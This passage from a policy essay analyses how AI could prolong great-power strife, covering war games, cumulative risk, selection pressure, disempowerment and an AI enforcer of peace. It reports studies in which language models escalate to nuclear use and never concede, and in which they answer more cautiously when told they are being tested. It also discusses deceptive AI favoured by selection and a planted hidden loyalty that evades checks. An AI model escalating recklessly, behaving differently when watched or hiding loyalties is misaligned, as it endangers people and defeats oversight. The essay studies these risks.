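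States can also use proxy wars to avoid fighting each other directly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and Kempkey and colleagues note that tension with NATO rose sharply only when Russia invaded openly in 2022. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones, and both governments kept quiet about it because publicity would have made the war harder to contain. AI might take away this option. If it helps companies and amateur investigators identify an attacker within days and publish the evidence, a government may have to respond to an attack it would have preferred to ignore.

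Some of today's disputes could escalate more directly. Chinese ships confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and the United States is bound by treaty to defend the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have great-power backers on opposite sides for the first time. At least six outside states have given material support to parties in Sudan's civil war.

Small wars might also make a great-power war more likely without turning into one. In a second formula, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the usual rate of great-power crises by the share that end in war, and then by a factor for the instability that smaller conflicts create. If great powers have one serious crisis every ten years and 2% of crises lead to war, the annual risk is 0.2%. An instability factor of 1.5 raises it to 0.3%. The factor might rise because proxy wars destroy trust, or because armies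 use them to test AI weapons that then alarm others.

The researchers think AI will probably raise the risk of escalation through autonomous weapons that hit the wrong target, decisions made too fast for diplomacy, and fabricated information. They add that the increase may be small and that AI could improve early warning. They also never estimate the risk of a great-power war by other routes, so their work shows which steps in the escalation deserve attention, but not how likely it is to run its full course.

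### War games with people

Games let researchers watch people handle a crisis that hasn't happened. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviewed methods for thinking about AI's future and found that experts' predictions tend to do badly. Avin considered role-play one of the more promising methods. That work led to Intelligence Rising, the game in which the moderator raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan after a ban on chip exports.

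*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played over four years. Races to build AI tended to destabilise the imagined world. Players often reached international agreements but then had trouble making them robust, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These patterns resemble what bargaining theory predicts, but they only weakly confirm it, because the facilitators who reported them had also designed the game and decided what happened whenever a player tried something the rules didn't cover. They acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions.

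RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and more controlled. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario, each designed for 10 to 16 players. The participants played senior American officials advising the President. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it.

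The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. Those who suspected China wanted responses that were incompatible with the ones favored by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. Many players also thought the government lacked the tools to deal with such an attack. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, infrastructure that could keep working during an attack, and a plan written in advance.

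The exercise is useful evidence about how blaming the wrong country could widen a limited conflict. But all the participants played the American side, so it couldn't show whether China would have retaliated, backed down or offered to help.

War game players seem to be cautious at least about using nuclear weapons, even though knowing that nobody will die could make them reckless. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American war games from the Cold War and found in 2018 that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario gave them reason to.

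### War games with language models

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are less reluctant to escalate, at least in some games. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises, all five models tended to escalate and most occasionally chose extreme violence, though those models are now long out of date.

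Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move. It chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its opponent's move.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of its games.

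| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's moves to all-out war. The simulation told only the model whose move was replaced that it was an accident.

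Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions. A model might fight less hard, but none ever chose a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed, but the difference is large enough that time pressure is a plausible cause.

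The game's rules also favoured escalation. Every game had a winner, and some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again, whereas constant strife has no final turn and no winner. The game most like constant strife was one in which two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other in a dispute over an alliance. In 40 turns, neither went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts, while one side slowly lost territory.

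A much larger study found less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about how far to escalate in a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers.

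Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so different models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from what the researchers counted, because a small chance of nuclear use at each choice adds up over a game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and both players made a choice each turn, for about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since a model answering a single question has no opponent that has just attacked it.

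Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Advice that changes when the same question is repeated is a poor basis for a decision about war. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and about 10% when it was advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

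In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced the problem to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. Four models played 80 games under each of four sets of rules.

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, but with a known final round | 100% |
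| The same as the first, but with public messages | 42.5% |

The third player's effect may be smaller than it appears, because war has more chances to start with three players. If each player attacked independently and just often enough to produce war in 65% of two-player games, adding a third would raise the figure to about 79% without making anyone more aggressive. The effect of messages is more interesting, because a player could promise peace and then attack. But a game that ends at the first attack can't show whether rivals would keep a conflict small.

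Minor changes in wording can also alter the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence stating that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' answers without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models' answers when it was included.

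Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised the only nuclear power in an invented conflict after nine scripted rounds of escalation. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Role-play of this kind can expose faults worth fixing, such as refusing ever to concede. It can't show what real leaders would do, since they fear for their families and answer to colleagues who can object. It is also a limited guide to the AI systems that governments use, because those have different instructions, access to secret documents and people checking their work. A model may behave better in a test than in use, or it may behave worse in a game that rewards winning than it would in a government office, where caution is rewarded.

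### What kept past rivalries limited

The Cold War superpowers usually had hours or days to think. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for nearly a week before he announced a blockade of Cuba. Automated cyberattacks could leave officials almost no time, and Payne's games with deadlines suggest that AI advisers might also become more aggressive when time runs short.

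AI could also give leaders more time to decide. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. Suppose officers need 20 of those minutes to check a warning, and AI reduces that to five. The president would have 25 minutes instead of ten. The gain would disappear if the government used the faster analysis to launch sooner.

In 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. AI could translate messages instantly and help each side check the other's account of an incident. But it could also forge a leader's voice or spread many false reports during a crisis, so a line such as the AI incident channel agreed to by the United States and China would need a way to prove who was speaking. Messages can help even when rivals distrust each other,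 as they did in Chupilkin's games, but war still broke out in 42.5% of the games with messages.

Known red lines helped keep conflict limited because each side could see what the other would fight over. Lynch gives the war in Ukraine as a recent example. The United States said it would defend every inch of NATO territory, but limited the weapons it gave Ukraine and discouraged attacks into Russia. The United States and Russia could therefore be on opposite sides of the war with less risk of fighting each other by mistake.

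Rivals in AI have few lines as clear as a border or a nuclear explosion. Nobody has agreed how much damage to a data centre is an act of war, or whether corrupting a training run counts at all. Governments could state their lines in advance, and AI might help them detect when someone had crossed one. But delegating decisions to AI could blur the lines that already exist. In Payne's games, AI models treated all-out nuclear war as the main line not to cross, whereas human leaders since 1945 have drawn that line at any use of nuclear weapons.

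Clear lines about which attacks would lead to war wouldn't stop smaller attacks, however. A government that knows a rival will go to war over a ruined power station, but not over a damaged cooling system, can keep damaging cooling systems.

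## What lasting strife would cost, compared with the alternatives

Constant strife would be expensive and destructive, but a society can usually rebuild what a war destroys. Other losses might be permanent. Every year of strife brings another chance of catastrophe, competition may gradually eliminate whatever doesn't help an actor compete, and rivals may hand control to their AI systems to keep up with each other. A single ruling power could avoid much of this, but it would create other dangers.

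### Risk that builds up

If there is a 1% chance each year of a war or accident from which civilisation never recovers, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The argument depends on strife lasting a long time and on the yearly risk staying well above zero. Constant strife lasts for decades by definition, though not necessarily for a century, and a 1% yearly risk over forty years would leave a 67% chance of escape. The yearly figure is harder to defend, because nobody has measured it and it may change.

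| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of getting through a century |
|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 90% |
| 1% throughout | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a twentieth each year | 82% |
| 1% at first, rising by a fiftieth each year | 4% |

Rivals might reduce the risk by learning, as the superpowers did when they set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a twentieth each year, the yearly risks never add up to more than 20%, so the world has almost the same chance of lasting a thousand years as a hundred. But lessons from one generation of weapons may not apply to the next. If new AI pushed the yearly risk back up to 1% once a decade, the chance of getting through the century would be about 45%, not much better than with no learning at all.

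Treating an uncertain risk as known also makes the sum misleading. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of getting through a century is now 53%, because there is an even chance that the yearly risk is only 0.1%. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be evidence for the lower figure and cut the estimated yearly risk to about 0.6%. That evidence calls for some caution, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it.

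A single gamble takes all its risk at once. A 10% chance of disaster is as dangerous as about ten years of strife with a 1% risk each year, and a 50% chance is as dangerous as 69 years. Someone who expected forty years of strife at that rate should therefore gamble to avoid it only if the risk of disaster was below about 33% and winning would end the danger. The timing of a catastrophe also matters, because people would have thirty more years if it came after thirty years of strife, and would lose those years if a gamble failed tomorrow.

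### What competition rewards

Even without a catastrophe, competition could produce a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the rise of farming as a precedent. Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming.

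Bostrom described two bleak versions of such a future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Both involve minds that run on computers and can copy and redesign themselves. In one, the minds replace more and more of their mental abilities with efficient software that they buy, until nobody is conscious. In the other, they remain conscious but give up play, art and friendship, because minds that do nothing but work outcompete those that don't.

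*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), an economic model of space settlement, shows how thoroughly competition can use up spare resources. Colonists in the model settle a star system, build up resources and then launch "seeds" to found colonies elsewhere. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty systems, so the first to arrive keeps them.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive. Colonists who flew faster would lose more seeds on the way but reach the next systems first. At the frontier, colonists keep giving up surviving seeds for speed until only one seed per colony survives on average, just enough to replace the colony that launched it. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, with colonists who fall behind hurrying after the frontier instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation.

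Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, applied evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and armies will adopt whichever systems help them compete, and that developers will copy the successful ones. If deceiving people or gaining power helps a system succeed, those behaviors will spread even if nobody intended them.

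Selection of any kind has three requirements:

- Variation. The competitors differ in how they behave.
- Inheritance. Successors resemble what came before, as when a company trains a new model on an old one's answers.
- Differential survival. Some competitors last longer or spread further because of those differences.

Great powers in constant strife meet these conditions poorly, because there are only a few of them and by definition none can eliminate the others. AI systems meet the conditions much better, because developers can make many versions, copy the best and retire the rest within months. So a state might survive for decades while competition transformed the AI systems that run it.

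People would do much of the selecting among AI systems, and they might favour those that are honest and easy to control, much as they bred wolves into dogs. But in constant strife, the buyers with the most money would be armies and intelligence agencies, which would have strong reasons to favour systems that deceive and overpower an enemy. Those systems would also have to obey their owners, and it's unclear whether developers can reliably combine that obedience with the ability to deceive and overpower others.

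### How quickly it would happen

Selection can change how wealth and power are divided even when every competitor survives. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests its whole surplus, while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on improving people's lives and so grows a tenth more slowly.

| Yearly growth if an actor reinvests everything | Yearly growth if it spends a tenth on welfare | Second group's share of resources after 50 years | After 100 years |
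|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% | 46% | 43% |
| 10% | 9% | 39% | 29% |
| 100% | 90% | 7% | 0.6% |

If economies grow at 3% a year, roughly the world economy's recent rate, an actor that spends generously on welfare loses little influence even over a century. If AI let economies double every year, that actor would have almost no influence left. This assumes that welfare spending contributes nothing to growth. That is usually wrong today, because healthy and educated people are more productive, but it could become true if machines did nearly all the work.

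Assadi also argues that competition might not reshape the world quickly, because when technology changes fast, a practice may lose its advantage before it has spread everywhere. And many countries keep practices that seem to hold them back, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. Constant strife might therefore end before competition had reshaped states very much. The effect of competition on AI systems is a greater concern because their generations are so much shorter.

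Selection might even favour peaceful actors. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. That could work among civilisations many light years apart, but on a single planet a nuclear war could kill the peaceful along with the aggressive.

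### What could halt it

Actors that can plan ahead don't have to submit to selection as animals do. They could compete as hard as anyone for a while, then use their gains to live well. A space probe, for instance, could carry instructions to build good lives after the frontier had moved on, which would barely slow it down. Assadi points out that this works when an actor has become safe from its rivals. In constant strife nobody becomes safe, so a government could put off living well forever, and its successors might forget why it had wanted to.

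AGI could help preserve the owner's original goal, since computers can correct copying errors and people could restore an earlier version of a system that had drifted. But a rival with fewer scruples would still be a threat, even if the goal were preserved perfectly.

Agreement could remove that threat. Hanson (2008) similarly argued that whether our descendants in space strip their environment or live more gently will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period.

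Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so strong that groups can ignore their competitors. If competition prevails whenever all three are missing, the chance that it will prevail is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

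where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the previous conditions are also missing. With invented values of 80%, 70% and 60%, the result is about 34%. Assadi doesn't offer an estimate, and uses the formula to show how confident someone would have to be about world government, coordination or defence to dismiss the danger.

Constant strife makes the first probability 100%, since a world government would end the strife. The second would also be high, although rivals might still agree to restrict a few especially harmful practices. The main hope would then be defence. Living on remote islands protected some hunter-gatherers until farmers had ships that could reach them, but AI rivals would find it harder to stay out of reach because they share computer networks and supply chains.

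### Handing decisions to machines

People could also lose control of a state or company that was winning. If waiting for human approval makes a government fall behind, it stops waiting, and its rivals do the same. Each step may be sensible for the government taking it, but after enough such steps, nobody understands the whole system well enough to take back control.

Human checks can become almost meaningless before anyone formally removes them. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them badly wrong, staff who have time to check only 100 at random have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. Software that flagged the riskiest cases would greatly improve their chances, but the staff would then depend on that software.

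*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single decisions to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence even if no AI system rebels, and voting and shopping alone may not preserve that influence. Losses in one area worsen losses in the others, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

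War strengthens the argument because it changes what governments need. In 1918, after years of asking its people to fight and work in factories, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women. A government fighting with machines would have less reason to make such concessions. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people either, because governments at war take what they need. The top rate of American income tax reached 94% in 1944.

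Rulers also have strong reasons to resist losing control. Letting software command an army risks a coup by whoever controls the software, or by the software itself. Governments may keep people in charge of the few decisions that matter most, even if that slows them down. They have done so with nuclear weapons, though a president could in principle entrust those to an automatic system. Keeping people in charge will be easier for rare decisions than for the thousands of small ones that lead up to them.

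Delegation also does little harm if the AI faithfully does what people want. The argument depends on alignment failing, meaning that the AI's goals don't match those of the people it should serve. Rivals in a hurry would have less time to test for such failures. But even a perfectly obedient AI could disempower most people if it obeyed only a small group of rulers.

### One system or many

There seems to be a strong argument for a single ruling power, which would face less pressure to cut corners. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still prefer many AI systems, because with only one, everything depends on whether it is aligned. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side.

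They argue that people would be safer with aligned AI systems as advocates, even if those systems were a minority. The systems might bargain on people's behalf, and people could join coalitions, much as small countries gain influence by acting together. The hope is reasonable, but small countries also suffer when their neighbours cooperate. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Unfriendly AI systems could similarly agree to divide the territory and resources that people still controlled.

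The argument is also much weaker when only a few systems survive. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is over 99% with fifty systems but only 27% with three. A long contest would likely leave a handful of great powers, and although each might run many AI systems, those systems would probably have much in common.

Rivals' systems might also be alike. Developers who use similar methods and data may make the same mistake, so there may be fewer independent chances of success than there are systems. In the model behind the table, all the systems succeed or fail together some of the time, with a 10% chance of success. The rest of the time, each has an independent 10% chance.

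| Surviving systems | Always independent | Share one outcome half the time | Share one outcome nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 16% |
| 50 | 99% | 55% | 19% |

The figures give the chance that at least one system is aligned. The copying that keeps rivals evenly matched could lower that chance, because a follower that steals the leader's model, or trains its own on that model's answers, may also acquire its hidden faults. Having several powers therefore protects people from a bad AI system only if the powers build their systems in different ways.

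Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer, on balance, several AI systems to one. But they warn that even where many systems are aligned, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long and ineffectual warfare between them. They accept that if such conflict is likely enough, betting once on a single system could be safer. Constant strife is the kind of conflict they have in mind, so their preference for several systems isn't a defence of it.

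The earlier arithmetic shows how bad strife would have to be for betting on a single system to make sense. If that system has a 10% chance of being aligned, the bet carries a 90% risk of disaster. Strife with a 1% risk of disaster each year would take 229 years to reach the same total risk, and at 5% a year it would take about 45 years.

But one system might eventually win anyway, in which case strife would only postpone the bet. At a 1% risk each year, the chance of lasting forty years is about 67%. If researchers used that time to raise the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%, the overall chance of a good outcome would be about 33%, compared with 10% at the start. If the chance of alignment were already 80%, waiting would make a good outcome less likely, since even guaranteed alignment would bring the overall chance to only 67%. Strife might also slow this research, since rivals would hide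 their methods and put their best people to work on weapons.

### The case for a single order

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It wouldn't need to arm against rivals, and it could forbid practices that spread only because they help actors compete. Bostrom suggests it could form without conquest if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same basic values.

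Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could have made nuclear weapons in a kitchen, for example, a few malicious people could have ruined many cities.

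The danger grows with the number of groups that have such a weapon. If each of ten groups has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the combined yearly risk is about 0.1%. With a thousand groups, it is nearly 10%. Bostrom argues that a world facing such a technology would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and small groups, and global government to stop states from using it on each other. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, but thinks nobody should be confident that there isn't one.

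Constant strife would make this problem worse. Rivals would invent weapons as fast as they could, and each would hesitate to let anyone else police its territory. But the argument supports only enough common authority to control the dangerous technology, which an international body with narrow powers might provide. The argument also depends on that authority remaining trustworthy once it can watch everyone.

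### The case against it

A tyranny over the whole world could last far longer than the dictatorships of the past. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a global totalitarian state would have no competitors, so its economy and science could stagnate without it falling behind. Its people would also have no outside example of a better life, whereas East Germans could watch West German television and see that people lived better there.

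In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained. He admitted that these were guesses, but they show how much he thought the risk depended on the number of independent countries.

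AI could remove some of the usual ways tyrannies end. Dictators die, and their successors often change course, as Stalin's did in the Soviet Union. Assadi notes that an AI system need not age, and that future medicine might let human rulers stay in power indefinitely. Machines could also replace the soldiers and officials whose disobedience has brought down governments.

A well-meaning singleton would also have trouble discovering its mistakes. When several countries try different policies, each can learn from the others' failures, and people can sometimes leave. A singleton could encourage local experiments, but it would decide which to allow and what counted as failure. A mistaken belief about what makes life worthwhile might then last as long as the singleton did.

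Having several powers only partly protects people from tyranny. Orwell's three warring superstates are all tyrannies. People living in constant strife might have nowhere better to flee to, and their governments might treat contact with foreigners as treason. But strife leaves a better chance that a terrible government will eventually fall, because a rival may defeat it or a change of leader may matter. That advantage shrinks if all the rivals have to adopt the same harsh methods to survive.

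The choice between lasting strife and rule by a single power therefore depends heavily on who that power would be and whether anyone could still remove it. A joint institution with limited powers and working elections could well be better than decades of strife, but permanent control by a secretive company or an untested AI system could easily be worse, even if it ended every war.

### Cooperation and muddling through

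Cooperation reduces these dangers without giving anyone permanent control. If it lowered the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century would rise from 37% to 90%. The gain would disappear if the agreement collapsed early, and the collapse might be dangerous if some members had disarmed while others cheated.

Agreements can also remove some of the pressure to sacrifice everything to competition. Countries don't have to merge or like each other to ban a practice they would all rather avoid. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise slows the loss of human control only if each side can trust the other to keep it, and the software that feeds information to a president is harder to inspect than a missile.

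Even if states were at peace, companies within them would still compete. The loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could continue under a perfect arms treaty, because a company that replaces its managers with cheaper AI puts pressure on others to do the same. Governments would also need domestic rules, such as laws that give people a share of AI's profits or reserve certain jobs for them. Cooperation between states makes such laws easier to pass, because a country that adopts them has less reason to fear falling behind a hostile rival.

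Muddling through does worse than firm cooperation on all these counts, but probably better than constant strife. Some risk of catastrophe still builds up. Rivals still give AI more authority than they would like, though less urgently than they would under constant attack. The biggest advantage of muddling through is that people can still change their minds, because no winner has taken control and the institutions that might fix a bad policy still work.

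Much of the danger in muddling through is that it could turn into constant strife. Suppose that each year it has a 0.3% chance of ending in catastrophe, a 2% chance of sliding into constant strife and a 2% chance of growing into firm cooperation. It would last about 23 years on average, with about a 7% chance of ending directly in catastrophe and a 47% chance of ending in strife. With these invented figures, a government could do more good by making the slide into strife less likely than by removing the direct risk of catastrophe, if it expected strife to carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and to last long enough.

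## How strife could end

Constant strife could end if one side wins, if one or all of the rivals collapse, if they exhaust themselves, or if they reach an agreement that holds. People who think strife is unlikely to last sometimes add a fifth possibility, that AI systems enforce a permanent peace.

Strife can last only if the combined chance of all the ways it could end is quite low. For it to have an even chance of lasting forty years, that combined chance must stay below about 1.7% a year, since 0.983⁴⁰ is about a half. Even one way out with a 20% chance per decade would reduce the chance of strife lasting forty years to 41%.

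### Victory, collapse and exhaustion

Victory ended the strife among China's Warring States, and it would end strife between AI rivals if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

The Cold War ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It had not lost a war to the United States, but its economy had stagnated for years and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had decided that the rivalry cost too much. An AI power could collapse in the same way, although a government that runs its factories and police with machines has less to fear from strikes and protests. Such a collapse might also create new dangers, because nobody could collect the country's AI models as thoroughly as the Soviet nuclear warheads. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996, but anyone with access to an AI model could have kept a copy.

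Exhaustion stopped the war between Iran and Iraq in 1988, after eight years, with the border roughly where it had started. Two years later Iraq invaded Kuwait, partly because the war had left it deep in debt. Exhausted rivals may stop fighting only until they recover, and automated factories could help them recover quickly.

### A machine that enforces the peace

Some people argue, more hopefully and more speculatively, that advanced AI would remove the cause of the strife. They start from the bargaining theory of war, in which rivals nearly always have some deal that both prefer to fighting but lack anyone to enforce it. Within a country, strangers sign contracts because the courts will punish whoever breaks them, but great powers have never trusted any institution enough to give it that power over them. They might trust an AI system if its makers could guarantee that it would follow fixed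 rules indefinitely. The rivals would give it enough weapons to punish cheats, then disarm and spend the savings on something better.

The argument assumes there is a deal both sides prefer to war, but no such deal exists if each side values the other's losses enough for their own sake. In Fearon's $100 game, where war costs each player $20, suppose each player also counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of s dollars. With no spite (s = 0), each player prefers any share above $30 to war. At s = 0.5, each needs more than $43. At s = 1, each needs more than $50, so no split of the $100 satisfies both.

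A government that cares only about staying ahead wants its rival's loss as much as its own gain, because a dollar its rival loses widens the gap as much as a dollar it earns. Supporters call such spite contrived, and few governments would say they feel it. In November 2026 Trump repeated his slogan about winning the AI race, now calling the technology "super intelligence", but he also suggested that the United States and China could set up safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Real governments probably care about both their rank and their people's welfare, which would leave some room for a deal, though less than the standard theory implies.

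States have sometimes created an enforcer above themselves, but these precedents are weaker than they look. The American states gave most of their military power to a federal government when they had just fought a war on the same side. Eleven states tried to leave 73 years after the constitution was ratified, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The members of the European Union accept a common court, but the Union has no army of its own and didn't try to stop Britain from leaving in 2020.

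### Who checks the enforcer?

Neither side would accept an enforcer that the other had built alone. Supporters suggest that the rivals' AI systems could train a new system together and inspect one another's weights. The rivals could then control the new system jointly, for example by splitting a digital key so that neither could alter it alone.

However, nobody can read a system's behaviour directly from its weights, so the rivals would have to rely on checks that also need verifying. One side might plant a hidden loyalty during training, then tamper with the software that looks for hidden loyalties. Supporters reply that the rivals need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. They add that people already live under laws and treaties without being able to inspect each other's minds.

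The worse betrayal by the enforcer would be, the more confident each side needs to be in its loyalty before accepting a settlement. Suppose the settlement is worth 45 to each side, continued strife 20 and betrayal 0. A side should accept the settlement if it puts the chance of betrayal below 1 − 20/45, or about 56%. If it values betrayal at −100 instead, the limit drops to about 17%. The supporters' reply is therefore strongest when strife is terrible and betrayal is survivable. But an enforcer strong enough to disarm great powers could do almost anything to them if it betrayed them.

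Governments might also forbid their AI systems to bargain. Supporters answer that leaders could then negotiate in person or use other systems, so the ban would last only if a country had irrevocably bound itself against making deals. That is a good answer about bargaining, but the enforcer also needs authority to use force, and it could do little if it had to wait for a president's approval before punishing his own country. The two leading AI powers are moving away from giving AI that authority. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

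### Would leaders hand over their weapons?

Supporters expect leaders to trust AI systems more as they use them. As armies and economies become more automated, leaders will depend on these systems for their most important work, and the systems will explain to them why a deal is better than war. A huge number of honest systems with human-level skills might be enough, even if none were superhuman.

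A general who lets AI plan his supply routes can watch it work every day and replace it when it fails, but leaders could not test a permanent handover of weapons this way. They might also be unable to tell a sound argument for the handover from a merely persuasive one, particularly if the AI systems making it would gain power from the deal. Some of the people building AI also object to giving it that much authority. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November 2026 that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI.

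The handover could happen in stages. Supporters think small agreements would lead to larger ones, perhaps quickly, because once all parties have a settlement they can accept, they all gain by ruling out future challenges to it.

The historical evidence is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of nuclear treaties from 1972 onward, but most of them later ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed that November to discuss nuclear risks, but Global Times considers three-way negotiations unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

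Supporters can answer that those treaties had no enforcer and that members could simply leave. The same fact explains why governments were willing to sign them. Suppose two rivals with 100 weapons each give the enforcer ten at a time:

- After four steps, the enforcer has 80 weapons and each rival has 60.
- After five, it has 100, as many as the two rivals together.
- After six, it has 120 and the rivals have 80 between them, so they can no longer take the weapons back by force.

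The first few steps can build confidence because the rivals could still reverse them. The sixth is just as small but permanent, so a government that was happy with the first five might refuse it.

### Talks against time

Strife might also end before the rivals reach a settlement. AI systems that could design a lasting peace could probably also design new weapons, and power could shift faster than negotiators can agree on how to divide it.

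Supporters accept that faster change makes promises harder to believe. They argue that it also makes failure more harmful, so a country that sees its rival approaching a decisive advantage will negotiate, or threaten, while it still can. Critics reply that the country might instead attack because it is too frightened to wait for negotiations.

Both reactions are plausible, so the outcome depends on how quickly each danger grows compared with the ability to make deals. If each year brings a 4% chance of a lasting settlement, a 2% chance of a war that destroys the rivals and a 2% chance that one of them gains a decisive lead, the settlement comes first half the time. If AI doubles all three chances, the settlement still comes first only half the time, though the strife ends sooner on average. AI makes a settlement more likely to come first only if it does more to help rivals agree than to help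 them attack or win, and nobody has shown that it would.

In this example, strife has less than a 4% chance of lasting forty years, even before counting any doubling caused by AI. The supporters could therefore be right that constant strife is unlikely but wrong about what would replace it.

### Whose peace it would be

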